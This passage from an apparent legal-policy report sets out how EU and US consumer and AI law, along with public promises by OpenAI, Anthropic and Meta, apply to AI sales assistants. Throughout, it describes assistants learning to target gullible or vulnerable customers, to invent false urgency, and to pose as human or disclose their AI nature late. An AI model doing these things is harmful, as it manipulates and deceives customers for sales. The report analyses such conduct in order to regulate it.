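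A related ban, which also covers unintended effects, protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness does not. If an assistant learned to single out the 2% of customers who find it hard to say no, the ban would apply only if that difficulty came from one of the listed causes and significant harm was likely. Fines for breaching either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

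Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design chatbots so that people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The late disclosure that preserved sales in 2019 would therefore break the rule. A shop that commissions an assistant and runs it under its own name can count as a provider. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. The duty covers only the fact that customers are dealing with an AI, so a shop can comply without telling them that it tunes the assistant on their purchases. Disclosing that tuning would be closer to giving them the information that halved persuasion in the British experiment.

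#### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more relevant to everyday selling because it does not require significant harm. According to the European Commission's summary, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. Article 11 allows authorities to stop a misleading practice without proving that the trader was careless or intended it. They could therefore act against a shop whose assistant falsely tells customers there are "only two left", regardless of how the assistant learned to write it.

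If a practice is likely to affect only a vulnerable group and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, the directive judges the practice by its effect on the average member of that group rather than on the average consumer. The grounds for vulnerability include age and credulity. A company that knows of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to target gullible users, would have trouble arguing that such an effect was unforeseeable.

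The Digital Fairness Act would update these rules. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the Commission planned to propose it in the fourth quarter of 2026. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026) reports that the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, also promised a proposal before the end of the year. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that in 2023 Parliament asked for legislation against addictive design and manipulative interfaces. A proposal creates no duties until Parliament and the member states adopt it.

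#### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant to. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so US law may cover a practice that leads many customers to overpay by $20 each. But the FTC often cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5 alone.

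The FTC's largest recent case of this type concerned web design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they monitor harm. The FTC was seeking information and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

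The FTC can also require a disclosure across a whole industry. Since May 2025, one of its rules has required sellers of event tickets to show the total price upfront, which StubHub had stopped doing after its experiment. Because the rule applies to all sellers, none is at a disadvantage for showing the full price.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online with the intent to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and sell them something. A clear disclosure protects the company from liability. Because the law requires intent, it probably does not cover an assistant that learns by itself to pose as a human. The company would have a weaker defence if staff noticed the behaviour in the logs and left it in place because sales were good. A newer state law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice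 whenever a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human, but it exempts bots used only for customer service.

### What assistant providers promise

OpenAI published its principles for advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026. It promised that ads would not influence answers and would be labelled and kept separate from them. It also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. In August 2025 it had written that it cared more about whether users accomplished what they came for than about time or clicks, though it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. The promise on time spent does not rule out goals such as the 5% rise in daily users that OpenAI was pursuing in October 2025.

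Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising and unrequested product placements. Under the constitution Anthropic has published for Claude, the model also must not manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency, even if the business deploying it instructs it to. This would apply to a furniture shop's assistant built on Claude, but this protection depends on the model recognising the tactic. Meta, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see.

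In the United States, these promises have some legal force, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception. But a promise to keep advertisers out of the answers does not cover tuning on purchases. OpenAI could keep its promise about advertising and still favor versions of ChatGPT whose users buy more through Wallet.
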